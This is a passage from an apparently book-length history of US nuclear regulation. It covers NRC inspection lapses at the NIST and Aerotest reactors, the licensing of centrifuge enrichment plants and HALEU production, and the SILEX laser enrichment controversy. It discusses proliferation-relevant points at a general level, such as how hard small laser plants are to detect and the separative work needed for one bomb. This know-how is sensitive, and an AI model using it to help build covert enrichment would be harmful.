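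According to Utility Dive, NIST blamed poor training, inadequate procedures and weak management. NIST had lost many experienced operators, and the others had had little chance to practise refuelling because of the pandemic.

NRC inspectors had seen much of the evidence beforehand. The Inspector General found that refuelling logs the inspectors had reviewed between 2016 and 2020 recorded four partly latched elements and more than ten occasions on which staff had used a special tool to deal with that problem. The inspectors reported no findings. NIST's own safety committee had warned about complacency and operator training, but the inspectors described its audits as useful and left those warnings out of their reports.

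The inspectors had also read the refuelling procedure and found it acceptable, although it told operators to line up a tool with a mark that didn't exist. One NRC official told the Inspector General that the procedure had seemed reasonable on paper, and that the only way to discover the mistake was to watch somebody follow the procedure or talk to the staff. NIST refuelled the reactor several times a year, but no inspector had watched the operators check the latches in the five years before the accident. The inspection guidance suggested about 37 direct observations of all kinds a year, and inspectors averaged 14. They scheduled visits mainly to meet the annual deadline, and the NRC allowed about four hours for the whole inspection procedure on fuel movement.

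The problem extended beyond NIST. The Inspector General looked at five years of inspections at four other large reactors and found that inspectors had watched staff move fuel at only one of them, in only one of those years. Staff at the University of Missouri's reactor move fuel about once a week.

After the accident the NRC was much more thorough. Because the fuel had exceeded the safety limit, NIST needed the NRC's permission to restart. A special inspection team investigated for 13 months and reported seven apparent violations in March 2022. In August NIST accepted a legally binding order that changed its licence. It had to get outside assessments of its safety culture, set up a panel to monitor that culture, and create a better system for finding and fixing problems. In return the NRC issued no violation notice and no fine. Operators also had to start checking the latches with a camera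 inside the reactor vessel. The NRC authorised the restart on 9 March 2023 (ANS Nuclear Cafe, *NRC approves restart of NIST test reactor*, 2023), 25 months after the accident.

### Aerotest's foreign owner

Aerotest lost its licence dispute because of its foreign ownership, not because of how it ran its reactor. The Atomic Energy Act forbids the NRC to issue a research reactor licence to any company that the NRC has reason to believe is owned or controlled by a foreigner, a foreign company or a foreign government. Aerotest's parent was Autoliv, a maker of car safety equipment headquartered in Sweden. The NRC had neither reviewed nor approved the transfer that put Autoliv in control.

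In October 2003 the NRC told Autoliv to sell the reactor, or to sell part of it and adopt a "negation action plan", a set of arrangements that keep foreigners out of decisions about the reactor. Dow's licence contains such a plan, which requires that a vice-president who is an American citizen have sole executive authority over the reactor. Dow can't change that without the NRC's written consent. Autoliv drew up a plan but didn't manage to give up foreign ownership and control.

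Aerotest applied to renew its licence in February 2005. NRC rules let a company that applies in time continue under its old licence until the agency decides, so Aerotest kept the reactor running until October 2010, when it stopped voluntarily. In May 2012 it asked the NRC to approve a sale to an American company, Nuclear Labyrinth. In July 2013 the NRC refused both the sale and the renewal and prohibited operation (NRC, *Aerotest Operations, Inc., Letter to Deny License Renewal and Transfer, and Issue Enforcement Order*, 2013). The dispute then went to the agency's five commissioners.

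The ban on foreign ownership was eventually enforced, but almost ten years passed between the first instruction and the order, and the reactor ran for seven of them. This should have been one of the easier rules to enforce, because it depends on who owns a company and requires no technical judgement about risk.

The NRC was also slow to act on damaged fuel. In 2005 an inspector marked for follow-up some fuel elements that were so deformed they had stuck in the core. In 2007 the inspector closed the matter because Aerotest planned to buy replacements. The company's data sheets for that year listed 20 stuck elements and had the word "crack" beside another. The inspector later told the Inspector General that closing the matter had been a mistake, and that he or she had never been trained on damaged fuel. The NRC issued a violation notice in December 2013, three years after the reactor had stopped.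 By then, 22 elements were known to have some damage.

David Slaughter bought the reactor in 2017 and hoped to restart the imaging business, but the damaged fuel ruined his plan. He blamed the previous owners and lax NRC oversight, and demanded $2 million in cash and $3 million in credit from the agency, according to Exchange Monitor's *Man can sue over failed imaging business with California reactor, NRC says*. The NRC rejected his claim twice, and he had not sued by the end of May 2024 (Exchange Monitor, 2024).

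### Has "minimum regulation" meant light regulation?

The inspection manual repeats several times the Act's instruction to impose only the minimum regulation on research reactors, but renewing a licence has still involved a lot of paperwork. Dow applied to renew its licence in April 2009, sent the NRC 19 supplements to the application, and got its answer in June 2014. By then the NRC's commissioners were concerned that renewal was too burdensome, as the NRC acknowledged when it began to consider changing the process.

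Inspection has been light, and at the larger reactors it was probably too light. The statute is not the only reason, since the NRC already had the power to watch refuelling at NIST and told inspectors in its manual to prefer doing so. Inspectors needed more time and a better timetable rather than more rules. A visit every two years seems easier to defend for a reactor the size of Dow's, where an accident could do much less harm.

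An owner can also suffer when a regulator has strict rules but is slow to act on requests. In 2008 and 2010, the University of Texas asked the NRC to let it use fuel with aluminium cladding, and the NRC never acted on the requests. In 2022 the university discovered that it had put two aluminium-clad fuel elements into its reactor by mistake, and reported itself. The NRC, which uses the same reactor to train its staff, issued a violation notice in May 2023.

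In December 2024 the NRC's *Non-Power Production or Utilization Facility License Renewal* (2024) abolished fixed terms for research reactor licences, and Dow's has had no expiry date since February 2025. This spares owners a long and expensive review, but the NRC also used renewals to bring old licences up to date. Aerotest's specifications, which dated from its original licence, didn't include a temperature limit for the fuel. Without renewal reviews, the NRC will have to rely more on its inspectors to notice such gaps.

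In 2024 the Inspector General told the NRC to update its guidance for those inspectors. Managers had said they saw no need. The contents list of the inspection manual that the NRC (2026) issued on 28 August shows new procedures for inspecting research reactors under construction, and many revisions that year to the procedures for power stations. The procedures for inspecting operating research reactors still date from February 2004.

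## Licensing centrifuge plants and test cascades, 1975 to 2026

By 1975 companies and universities had been running licensed reactors for nearly twenty years, but nobody had applied for a licence to enrich uranium. The government still owned all the production plants, and President Ford wanted private companies to build and own the next ones.

One group, Uranium Enrichment Associates, planned a large gaseous diffusion plant and expected to sell about 60 per cent of its output abroad. It was a partnership of the engineering firm Bechtel, the Williams Companies and Goodyear. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which had inherited the AEC's enrichment plants, drafted an invitation to companies to build centrifuge plants of 1 to 3 million SWU a year. Both plans depended on government help. Ford's bill, the Nuclear Fuel Assurance Act, would have let the government promise that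 help.

The partnership needed that help partly because enrichment was secret. A 1976 White House file, *Elements of a Compromise on Uranium Enrichment*, includes the partnership's testimony to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Power companies worried about a "dead horse", a plant they had already agreed to support but that never worked. Banks had the same worry and still couldn't check the classified process themselves. The partnership therefore asked the government to guarantee the process until a year after the plant had shown it could run commercially.

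### Security questions in the Ford White House

In June 1975 the State Department sent the White House a paper on how private ownership of enrichment plants would affect security. The paper considered whether enriched uranium would be more likely to fall into the wrong hands, whether the government could still keep the technology secret, and whether private plants would encourage other countries to enrich. It predicted no serious harm on any of these points. Contractors had been running the government's plants for about thirty years, and companies had been able to own enriched uranium for more than ten. More people would have to learn how enrichment worked, but that would happen whoever owned the new plants. The paper also said that prompt American expansion would discourage other countries from building their own plants.

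The comparison with contractors was weaker than it looked, because a contractor ran the plant for a fee, whereas an owner would have customers and lenders to satisfy, many of them foreign. The paper accepted that private owners might have "some incentive for foreign ties", and relied on secrecy law and export licences to deal with it. It was also defending a policy the president had already chosen.

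NRC staff described a more practical problem in a paper filed alongside the State Department's. They planned to use the existing two-step rules for reactors. But an enrichment plant consists of many similar units, and its owner would want to start each group as soon as it was ready. The NRC's lawyers concluded that starting the first group would count as operating the plant, so the owner would need an operating licence by then. Every later group would need an amendment to that licence, and anyone affected could ask for a hearing each time. The staff thought this would burden both sides without making the public any safer. They suggested asking Congress to allow one operating licence for the plant's full planned output.

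Congress had other objections to Ford's bill. The Joint Committee wanted both houses to have 60 days to review each contract, and was also considering funding a new government-owned diffusion plant. The White House was willing to spend $150 million to $200 million on planning such a plant as a backup, but refused to let the government plant go first or to limit the bill to centrifuges. Congress never passed the bill.

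In 1977 President Carter decided that the government would build a centrifuge plant itself, at Piketon, Ohio. *The American Gas Centrifuge* (Waters, 2003) reports that by 1985 the government had built two of the six planned process buildings and briefly run its first production machines. The government then abandoned the project because demand for enriched uranium had fallen and a laser method looked promising. The empty buildings later became the site of most American centrifuge development.

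### One licence to build and run

Congress took up licensing again in November 1990, when Louisiana Energy Services was preparing to apply for a licence for a private centrifuge plant. It added what is now section 193 of the Act (42 U.S.C. § 2243). An enrichment company now needs a single licence to build and operate a plant, issued under the parts of the Act that deal with nuclear material.

The NRC must prepare a full statement of the plant's environmental effects. It holds a single formal hearing on building and running the plant, and must finish the statement before the hearing ends. If the decision is favourable, the NRC issues the licence and the company can build. Before the plant starts, the NRC must inspect it, confirm that the company built it as the licence requires, and publish the result. The company can then operate the plant without another licensing decision.

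The company must also carry liability insurance, in an amount the NRC thinks appropriate, and show that it will have the money to clean up and close the plant. For example, it can pay into a trust or buy a bond. Congress excluded new enrichment plants from the Price-Anderson system, which limits what a reactor's owner has to pay after an accident.

For investors, this is clearly better than the reactor's two approvals. They know before construction whether the government will let the plant run, and they can start it in stages without risking a new hearing each time. Opponents also benefit, because they can argue about the whole plan before anyone has spent billions on it. Justice Douglas had wanted this for reactors in the Detroit case of 1961, when designs were still changing fast. By 1990, centrifuge plants had been running in Europe for years, so an applicant could describe a complete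 plant in advance.

The NRC mainly loses a second chance to refuse permission. Suppose that during construction geologists find a greater earthquake risk at the site than anyone expected. The owner of a new reactor would still have to persuade the NRC that the reactor was safe to run, whereas the owner of an enrichment plant would only have to show that the plant matched the licence. The NRC could still order changes or suspend the licence, but it would have to justify taking away a permission it had already given. Section 193 also does not give the public a hearing on the inspection results.

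So the NRC can still easily stop a plant that is badly built, but it is harder for it to reverse its approval of a well-built one. It has recovered some of that control through licence conditions that bar a company from taking a particular step until inspectors have visited and the NRC has agreed in writing.

### Claiborne, New Mexico and Ohio

Louisiana Energy Services applied in 1991 to build a plant in Claiborne Parish, Louisiana, between two small, mostly Black communities. Residents opposed the application at the licensing hearing. In 1997 the NRC's licensing board refused to authorise the plant, partly because NRC staff had not investigated whether racial discrimination had affected the choice of site. The commissioners decided in 1998 that the staff did not have to investigate this, but required more work on how the plant would affect the two communities. The company withdrew its application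 that April, after seven years.

The company tried again in December 2003, with a site near Eunice, New Mexico. Its main backer was Urenco, the enrichment business that grew out of the British, Dutch and West German joint venture of 1970. The licensing board took evidence on the disputed environmental questions and decided them in two rulings. According to the NRC's findings, the Atomic Energy Act makes a hearing mandatory, so the board also had to review the parts of the application that nobody disputed. The company got its licence in June 2006.

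The first cascade started in 2010. The company then added more, and the NRC inspected new cascades before they received uranium. The plant could earn money from its first machines while workers installed the rest, as the NRC's staff had wanted to make possible in 1975. Its capacity has reached 4.4 million SWU a year, enough for about a third of American demand, according to NEI Magazine. World Nuclear News' *Urenco USA given go-ahead for 10% enrichment* describes it as the only commercial enrichment plant operating in the United States, with another 700,000 SWU due by 2027.

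In 1975 NRC staff warned that the Act did not allow a foreign-controlled company to hold an enrichment licence. That ban covers production and utilization facilities, and enrichment plants no longer count as production facilities for domestic licensing. In 1996 Congress added a ban on foreign control to section 193, but it applies only to the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which took over the government's diffusion plants, and to its successors. A European company can therefore own the country's main enrichment plant, though the NRC may still refuse any applicant on security grounds.

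USEC became fully private in July 1998. It planned a large centrifuge plant in the government's abandoned buildings at Piketon. The NRC's staff finished their review in September 2006 with the *Safety Evaluation Report for the American Centrifuge Plant in Piketon, Ohio*, and USEC got its licence in April 2007.

USEC couldn't raise the money to build the plant. WISE Uranium Project's *Centrus Portsmouth "American Centrifuge Plant" project, USA*, a chronology compiled by a non-governmental group, records its attempts. USEC asked the Department of Energy for a $2 billion loan guarantee but got research money instead. In June 2012 the two agreed on a $350 million programme, with the government paying 80 per cent. By November 2013 the price of enrichment had fallen to its lowest in more than a decade, and USEC said the plant could not pay for itself without more government support. It went bankrupt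 in 2014 and emerged as Centrus Energy. Nobody built the commercial plant, but its licence stayed in force and was later useful for a much smaller project.

### The Lead Cascade, a licence for development

Before building the Piketon plant, USEC wanted to find out how reliable its centrifuges were. It tested individual machines at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and then needed to test many of them connected in a cascade. Even this test required an NRC licence, because USEC would be handling and enriching uranium. USEC applied in February 2003 for a licence for a test plant called the Lead Cascade and received it on 24 February 2004.

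The licence covered up to 240 full-size centrifuges and up to 250 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas. USEC could enrich the gas to 10 per cent, according to an NRC (2024) notice. But the company could not build up a stock of enriched uranium. A cascade separates the gas into one stream with more uranium-235 and another with less. In the Lead Cascade the two streams flowed back together, which restored the original mixture, and the gas went round again. Staff could remove enriched gas only as small laboratory samples. They could also occasionally remove a little depleted gas and then top up the cascade.

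This arrangement hardly limited what USEC could learn. The machines separated gas as they would in a commercial plant. USEC used samples to measure how well they did so, and learned over years of operation how often the machines and the equipment around them broke down.

The limit on gas mattered more than the limit on machines. If the gas was originally natural uranium, 250 kilograms of it contained only about 1.2 kilograms of uranium-235. Even perfect separation would have yielded about a quarter of the 5 kilograms that puts a plant in the NRC's highest security category. But Centrus later estimated that 120 centrifuges, half the number in the licence, could make about 6,000 kilograms a year of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent.

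The 250-kilogram limit applied only to the gas on the site at any one time. Under that limit alone, a company could have produced a large amount of enriched uranium by removing enriched gas and bringing in fresh gas every week. The rule against withdrawing product prevented this, provided USEC obeyed it. The NRC required a material accounting plan to check that it did, as well as security plans for the uranium and for the classified equipment.

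The small quantity also made the review much simpler. The NRC treated the Lead Cascade as a laboratory-scale facility for experiments, so USEC did not need liability insurance. The agency prepared a short environmental assessment instead of the full environmental impact statement that section 193 requires for a commercial plant. According to the NRC's *Notice of Availability of Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2004), the public's exposure to radiation would be less than 0.0001 per cent of the legal limits. The NRC gave the public a chance to request a hearing, but nobody did.

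The review still covered many subjects, including the company's finances, fire safety, emergency plans and the weather. USEC had designed the building to withstand a 100-mile-an-hour tornado, for instance, while the studies the NRC's staff consulted suggested about 110. The staff accepted the lower figure, partly because a tornado could release so little uranium.

After the NRC issued the licence, its inspectors spent months reviewing whether the cascade was ready. The agency then took over supervision from the Department of Energy before it let USEC put in uranium, NEI Magazine reported. The centrifuges first ran in 2006. In April 2013 the company finished a 120-machine cascade at the site, the size it would use in a commercial plant. Centrus shut the Lead Cascade in February 2016, a decision the NRC describes as financial, then removed the uranium and dismantled the equipment.

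For about ten years, a company developed one of the world's most sensitive technologies under a federal licence whose limits kept it from accumulating a dangerous product. The limits did not stop the company, Centrus, from learning much more about running a full cascade by 2016. That knowledge was also dangerous, and only the secrecy rules controlled what Centrus did with it.

### Sixteen machines and just under 20 per cent

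Centrus used that knowledge three years later, in 2019, when the Department of Energy gave it a $115 million contract, without competitive bidding, to build a cascade of 16 centrifuges at Piketon and enrich uranium to 19.75 per cent. Some designers of new reactors want fuel enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU. Four members of Congress, from both parties, asked why the civilian nuclear programme was paying for work that they thought would mostly benefit defence.

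The target of 19.75 per cent was just below the 20 per cent at which uranium legally becomes highly enriched, but uranium at that level is much closer to weapon-grade than ordinary reactor fuel is. A plant that starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium and enriches to 4 per cent still has to remove about 167 atoms to reach 90 per cent, compared with about 28 if it has already enriched to 19.75 per cent.

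Centrus needed only an amendment to the licence for the unbuilt commercial plant. It applied to the NRC in April 2020, and the NRC approved the amendment on 11 June 2021 after an environmental assessment. Ohio Nuclear-Free Network and Beyond Nuclear challenged the amendment in a federal appeals court. The court dismissed their case in November 2022 because they had not requested a hearing from the NRC in the way its rules require.

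The amendment let Centrus build the cascade but did not yet let it enrich anything. The permission also had an expiry date, which the NRC extended twice as the project fell behind, first by six months and then to the end of 2024. WISE Uranium Project's chronology gives the later steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Centrus finishes building the cascade |
| 12 June 2023 | After readiness inspections, the NRC lets Centrus possess uranium at the site and put it into the cascade |
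| 21 September 2023 | The NRC lets Centrus possess and use enough uranium to make the first 20 kilograms of HALEU |

Centrus began production in October 2023. The first batch contained less than 4 kilograms of uranium-235, which would fall into the lowest security category for uranium of this enrichment. The middle category begins at 10 kilograms. The government then wanted 900 kilograms of enriched uranium gas a year, which would contain about 120 kilograms of uranium-235. The NRC could therefore see the cascade work with a small amount of material before deciding whether to allow a larger amount.

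The public can only partly see how well Centrus has followed the rules. In March 2023 the NRC reported apparent violations after a special inspection at the plant but did not disclose what they were. This secrecy is probably unavoidable when describing a violation might reveal how the centrifuges work, but it means outsiders have to trust the NRC's judgement.

The site is now returning to commercial use. On 1 July 2026 Centrus announced that it had signed a $900 million contract with the Department of Energy and intended to move the 16-machine cascade to commercial operation (Centrus Energy, *Centrus Signs Contract with Department of Energy for $900 Million Award*, 2026). *Centrus Signs $900M DOE Contract* (Patel, 2026) describes it as the country's only HALEU cascade. In late October, Centrus sent the first new centrifuge from its Tennessee factory to Piketon for a much larger expansion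 (World Nuclear News, *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion*, 2026). Centrus expects the new capacity to start in 2029. It has also agreed to supply HALEU from that year to Oklo, a company developing small reactors (World Nuclear News, *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment*, 2026).

### How a company raises its enrichment ceiling

The New Mexico plant's licence originally let it produce uranium enriched to 5.0 per cent and possess uranium enriched to 5.5 per cent, presumably to allow for small overshoots. In November 2023 the company, now called Urenco USA, asked to go up to just under 10 per cent, so that power stations could run longer between refuellings and some new reactors could use the fuel.

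Most of the NRC's review was about accidents. If enough uranium-235 collects in one place, a chain reaction can start by itself, and at higher enrichment a smaller amount is enough. The plant's designers had made many pumps, pipes and containers too small for this to happen at enrichments of up to 6 per cent. At 10 per cent, their size alone no longer made some of them safe. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report* on the request, the company recalculated the risks and made the dimensions and spacing of such equipment formal safety controls, which it must maintain and check. It also changed its storage cabinets so that workers could place sample bottles only in a chequerboard pattern.

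The staff read the company's whole submission and examined selected accidents in detail, but did not recalculate everything themselves. They asked for more information twice, in July and September 2024. The company had no failure data for some of its estimates, so it relied on engineering judgement based on its own 14 years of operation and on similar plants abroad. The staff accepted this because the calculations had a large enough safety margin.

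The NRC approved the amendment in December 2024, with several conditions. Operators could not set the plant's control system to produce anything above 5.0 per cent until the NRC had inspected the changes, and the company had to give 60 days' notice so the agency could schedule the inspection. They could never set it to 10 per cent or more, although the enrichment might briefly go that high while they were adjusting a cascade. The company also had to keep the new material, and any parts that had touched it, out of its recycling and decontamination areas, which the NRC had not yet reviewed for higher enrichment.

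Inspectors then spent about a year checking a sample of the new controls and whether operators had been trained on them. Urenco received a second amendment in August 2025 and asked for final permission on 29 September. The NRC gave it the next day, in its *Authorization to Produce Uranium Hexafluoride* (2025), but still barred the new material from the recycling and decontamination systems until another inspection. The process took 22 months from the first request, and the NRC could have stopped it at the amendment or at the inspection.

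The licence limits quantity separately. For example, the company may store up to 25,000 cylinders of enriched uranium on its outdoor pad, and the amendment didn't change that limit. Raising one limit doesn't automatically raise the others, so the NRC can consider each risk separately.

These ceilings are legal limits, and the machines can exceed them. Urenco USA told the NRC that it needed no new buildings, technologies or control systems to raise enrichment from 5 to 10 per cent. The same centrifuges could do it with different settings. The NRC therefore depends on its own inspectors and on the company's programme for detecting unauthorised enrichment. The programme has to detect such production before it reaches a certain amount of uranium-235, but the NRC keeps that amount secret. The Lead Cascade held so little gas that a violation could have done only limited harm. A commercial plant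 holds far too much uranium to limit the harm in this way, so violations have to be detected quickly.

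## Laser enrichment, from private laboratories to the 2026 licence

Diffusion plants and centrifuges separate uranium isotopes by weight, but lasers can separate them by the light they absorb. As the physicists Raizen and Slakey explain in their debate, *The Benefits and Risks of Laser Isotope Separation*, each isotope responds to slightly different wavelengths, so a finely tuned laser can give energy to one and leave the other almost unaffected. The extra energy changes how those atoms or molecules behave, which lets the operator separate them from the rest.

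Governments look for secret enrichment plants partly by checking for large buildings in satellite pictures, heavy power use and waste heat. A small plant that needed little electricity might show none of these signs. James Acton (2013), a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this point about a proposal to replace the old diffusion plant at Paducah, Kentucky, with a laser plant a quarter of its size. He expected electricity use to fall by far more than three-quarters, and said similar activities in other countries would be extremely hard to detect.

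### Exxon and Avco

American companies were working on laser enrichment by the 1970s. At Avco's research laboratory in Everett, Massachusetts, Richard Levy and Sargent Janes developed a way to enrich uranium vapour. According to the optics society Optica, Avco lacked the money to take it further, so it formed a joint venture with Exxon Nuclear, hoping to build a private enrichment business. Exxon Nuclear was one of the companies in the AEC's enrichment programme. The National Academies report that Exxon also pursued a second laser process, which worked on molecules instead of atoms. The government was then paying for research on both methods.

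Avco's founder, Arthur Kantrowitz, worried at first that the process might be too easy to copy. "A garage operation for separating uranium isotopes is a frightening thing," he said. In 1978 the two companies asked twelve experts in science, foreign policy and arms control to judge whether their process would help weapons to spread. Physics Today's *Laser enrichment process called proliferation resistant* reports the panel's favourable verdict and describes the companies' request as highly unusual. But the companies had chosen the panel, and outsiders could not easily check its work because much of the research was secret.

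Exxon Nuclear applied to the NRC in about 1979 but later withdrew the application, so the NRC never had to rule on it. In its letter to the NRC, the company reported significant progress and called the technology highly promising, but said it had to consider other factors that affected private investment.

Private researchers in this field were also subject to secrecy rules. According to NRC's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013), anyone in the United States who makes an invention useful for producing special nuclear material must report it to the Department of Energy, unless they have applied for a patent. The department then tells the inventor which parts, if any, are Restricted Data. The AEC's 1972 notice delayed secrecy for new separation methods until the work showed "reasonable potential".

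Officials didn't always wait for a report. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, a later head of the department's classification office, told the Federation of American Scientists newsletter Secrecy News that officials had long approached companies whose work needed review. He remembered one case in which the government had classified a private process that, like Avco's, used lasers on uranium vapour, but he did not name the company.

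### SILEX and the classification of 2001

The government kept working on lasers after Exxon withdrew its application, and the promise of a laser process was one reason it abandoned its centrifuges at Piketon in 1985. By 1998 it had spent $1.8 billion on the process at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, according to Laser Focus World's *US Enrichment Corp. shuts down AVLIS* (1999). USEC continued the programme after it became a private company that year and spent another $100 million, but its board suspended the work on 9 June 1999. USEC thought that solving the remaining problems would take at least another year and raise the cost of a plant above $2.5 billion. Livermore's programme leader said he was "stunned and dismayed" and insisted that the process worked.

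USEC still had another laser process, SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation). The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing it since 1992, and in 1996 USEC had bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. SILEX used uranium hexafluoride, which enrichment companies already handled every day and which is easier and cheaper to work with than the liquid uranium metal that Livermore's process needed.

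The United States and Australia had to sign an agreement before they could share the technology. In November 1999, President Clinton sent Congress the text with an unclassified assessment of the risk that the agreement would help nuclear weapons spread (Clinton 1999, *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Australia-United States Peaceful Nuclear Technology Transfer*). The assessment supported the transfer, but Slakey quotes its warnings that a laser plant "might be easier to build without detection" and that SILEX would probably revive interest in laser enrichment, including among countries looking for an easier way to make material for weapons.

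On 26 June 2001 the Department of Energy announced in the Federal Register (2001) that the Secretary had classified "certain elements" of SILEX as Restricted Data. The two-paragraph notice doesn't identify the elements. The department had to publish it under its 1998 rules, and this was the first time it had used those rules.

The owners did not contest the decision. An official described the process as "non-adversarial", according to Secrecy News' *DOE CLASSIFIES PRIVATELY HELD INFO* (2001). The owners probably had little reason to object, since they would need the government's cooperation to build a plant and secrecy made it harder for competitors to copy them. The newsletter's editor, Steven Aftergood, called the decision a highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech. But because no owner objected, the courts were unlikely to rule on whether it was constitutional.

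In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop their private centrifuge research. With SILEX, the government let the developers continue as long as they kept the important parts secret. Classification controlled who could learn about the process but did not limit how far the companies could develop it.

### The test loop and the unused licence

USEC later concentrated on centrifuges. In May 2006 General Electric signed an exclusive agreement for SILEX, as Laser Focus World's *LASER ISOTOPE SEPARATION* (2006) reports. The agreement gave General Electric, which had hoped to develop centrifuges in 1960, another chance to enter the enrichment business. Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), a venture of General Electric's nuclear partnership with Hitachi, took over the work.

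GLE built an experimental installation called the Test Loop at General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. The plant already had an NRC licence to handle enriched uranium, so the NRC approved the Test Loop by amending that licence. USEC, by contrast, had needed a separate licence for its Lead Cascade, which tested a technology that European companies had used commercially for decades.

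An amendment made sense if the question was whether the site could handle the extra uranium safely, because the plant already had guards, uranium accounts and trained staff. But GLE would also use the Test Loop to find out whether laser enrichment worked well enough to sell. General Electric was satisfied with the tests it completed in 2010 and wanted to build a full-scale plant (Laser Focus World, *LASER ISOTOPE SEPARATION*, 2011). By the time the public was arguing over the commercial plant, the company had already gained much of the knowledge that worried critics.

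The NRC licensed the commercial plant, also in Wilmington, on 25 September 2012. Aftergood (2012) notes in *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department* that arms control advocates, including his own organisation, had argued against using SILEX.

GLE never built the plant. An enrichment licence permits construction but doesn't require it. When Slakey and Cohen wrote about the application in 2010, GLE had not yet decided whether to commercialise the technology, and by 2013 it was discussing a plant at Paducah instead.

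### A petition to assess the technology

In a March 2010 article in *Nature*, Francis Slakey of the American Physical Society and Linda Cohen, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, urged Congress to discourage work on more advanced enrichment, because they thought the risks outweighed the benefits. They also wanted the NRC to consider whether to stop SILEX. National Public Radio pointed out that the NRC doesn't normally make that kind of decision (UC Irvine, *Laser nuclear technology might pose security risk*, 2010). Slakey replied that he and Cohen strongly supported nuclear power and wanted to protect its future.

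The petition that Slakey filed for the society on 10 November 2010 asked for much less. It would have added one sentence to the NRC's rules, requiring anyone who applied to build an enrichment plant, or a plant that recovers plutonium from used fuel, to assess "the proliferation risks that construction and operation of the proposed facility might pose". Proliferation here means the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries or groups. The petition suggested three questions:

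- Could someone easily alter the design to divert nuclear material?
- Could someone build and run such a plant without detection?
- Does the technology need unusual parts whose purchase would reveal a secret plant?

The NRC received 2,389 responses. Most were identical emails in support, but there were also 50 individual letters in favour, including one from members of Congress, and only two against. One group of supporters, including the watchdog POGO, complained that the path to commercial use included no "formal pause to assess proliferation risks".

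The NRC licensed the Wilmington plant before answering the petition. Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012) had reported that the agency planned to do so. The commissioners refused the petition in May 2013.

#### The case for an assessment

The Atomic Energy Act forbids the NRC to issue a licence that would be "inimical to the common defense and security". Slakey and Cohen argued that this ruled out licensing a technology that made secret plants much harder to find. The company's representatives pointed to a 2005 case in which the NRC had declined to consider proliferation when it licensed another enrichment plant. Slakey and Cohen replied that the 2005 decision dealt only with environmental law and left the Atomic Energy Act question open.

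They also compared the risks with the benefits. Enrichment for American reactors cost about $1.8 billion in 2007. If lasers halved that cost and power companies passed on all the savings, the average household would save about 66 cents a month. They put the greatest likely saving at 45 cents a month, after allowing for growth in nuclear power and the company's forecast that it would win at most a quarter of the market.

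This is a useful check on claims about cheap electricity, but it leaves out the main argument for a laser plant in 2026, which was that it would make the United States less dependent on Russian enrichment.

The better argument for the petition is that a profitable plant would show other countries that laser enrichment works, even if secrecy rules protected the design. More than twenty countries had tried it without much success, according to Slakey and Cohen, and such proof might persuade some of them to try again. The government had made much the same point in its 1999 assessment, which the NRC helped to prepare.

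#### The NRC's refusal

The NRC objected mainly that a company should not write such an assessment, because it lacks access to secret intelligence about which governments or groups might want the technology. The State Department and other agencies have that access, and the NRC said they had already considered SILEX in 1999. The NRC also thought that the President and Congress should set national policy on the spread of nuclear weapons, and that a hearing on one company's licence was a poor place to do so.

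GLE had commissioned its own assessment. The petition argued that the assessment had caused no delay, added little cost and revealed no secrets. But GLE did not include it in the application, and the NRC did not consider it.

The NRC also thought its existing rules dealt with the practical risks. Guards and material accounting protect the uranium, security clearances protect the design, and export licences control sales abroad. The NRC wrote that it "does not encourage or discourage the development of a particular technology". It also said it did not consider whether a licence might show the world that a technology was commercially viable.

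The commissioners' instructions suggest that they didn't want to settle the legal question. The staff had written in their draft that proof of commercial viability was "not a valid regulatory basis" for refusing a licence under the Act. The commissioners changed this to say that it was not a consideration in the licensing process (Bavol, 2013, *STAFF REQUIREMENTS*). The new wording describes the NRC's practice and leaves open what the Act allows. The commissioners also told the staff to check periodically that the rules were strong enough for technologies the NRC had not licensed before.

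#### How good are the arguments?

The NRC was right that a company knows too little to judge the worldwide risk. A company also has an obvious reason to reach a favourable answer, as Exxon and Avco did in 1978. These are reasons not to have the company write the assessment, but the NRC could have asked the State Department for an up-to-date one before each decision on a new technology.

The NRC's answer about secret plants was less convincing, because it described a commercial plant, which is built to supply many reactors. It said that the Wilmington plant would need nearly 100 acres and about as much energy as a centrifuge plant, so people would be sure to notice it. Critics were worried about someone copying the process on a much smaller scale. Making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 SWU, less than a thousandth of what the NRC later allowed a laser plant at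 Paducah to produce in a year. One critic told the NRC that even an inefficient pilot plant could be dangerous.

The 1999 assessment supports the NRC's claim that somebody had looked at the risk. However, officials wrote it seven years before General Electric took over the project, to decide whether SILEX could be transferred from Australia to the United States. The law doesn't require such an assessment for technologies developed entirely in the United States. For those technologies, the NRC relied on secrecy and the duty to report inventions. The government can then decide whether to classify a design, but nobody has to consider whether a commercial plant is a good idea.

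Acton was not necessarily against the technology and thought its benefits might outweigh its risks. But he told The National Interest, for its article *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*, that nobody in the government was doing a thorough analysis, and that it was "crazy" to allow commercial use before somebody had done one.

Refusing a licence might also have achieved little, because SILEX came from Australia and its owners could have taken it to another country. Slakey and Cohen thought that even a delay would help, because earlier enrichment technologies had spread to hostile countries only after somebody had proved them at industrial scale. Snyder (2016) later studied the risk in *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology*. According to Space War, he expected laser enrichment to spread if a commercial plant succeeded,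 as diffusion and centrifuges had. He suggested regulating the lasers themselves, which would also cover people who never apply for a plant licence.

In practice, the NRC decides whether to license an enrichment plant by judging whether that plant is safe and secure. The Act may be worded broadly enough to let the NRC consider whether a technology should exist at all, but the agency has chosen to leave that decision to the President and Congress.

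### The Paducah licence of 2026

GLE now planned to build at Paducah, where the government had stored depleted uranium left over from decades of gaseous diffusion. This material still contains some uranium-235. Lasers could raise the concentration back to the natural level, which would give the company uranium to sell without mining any. They could also enrich uranium further for reactor fuel.

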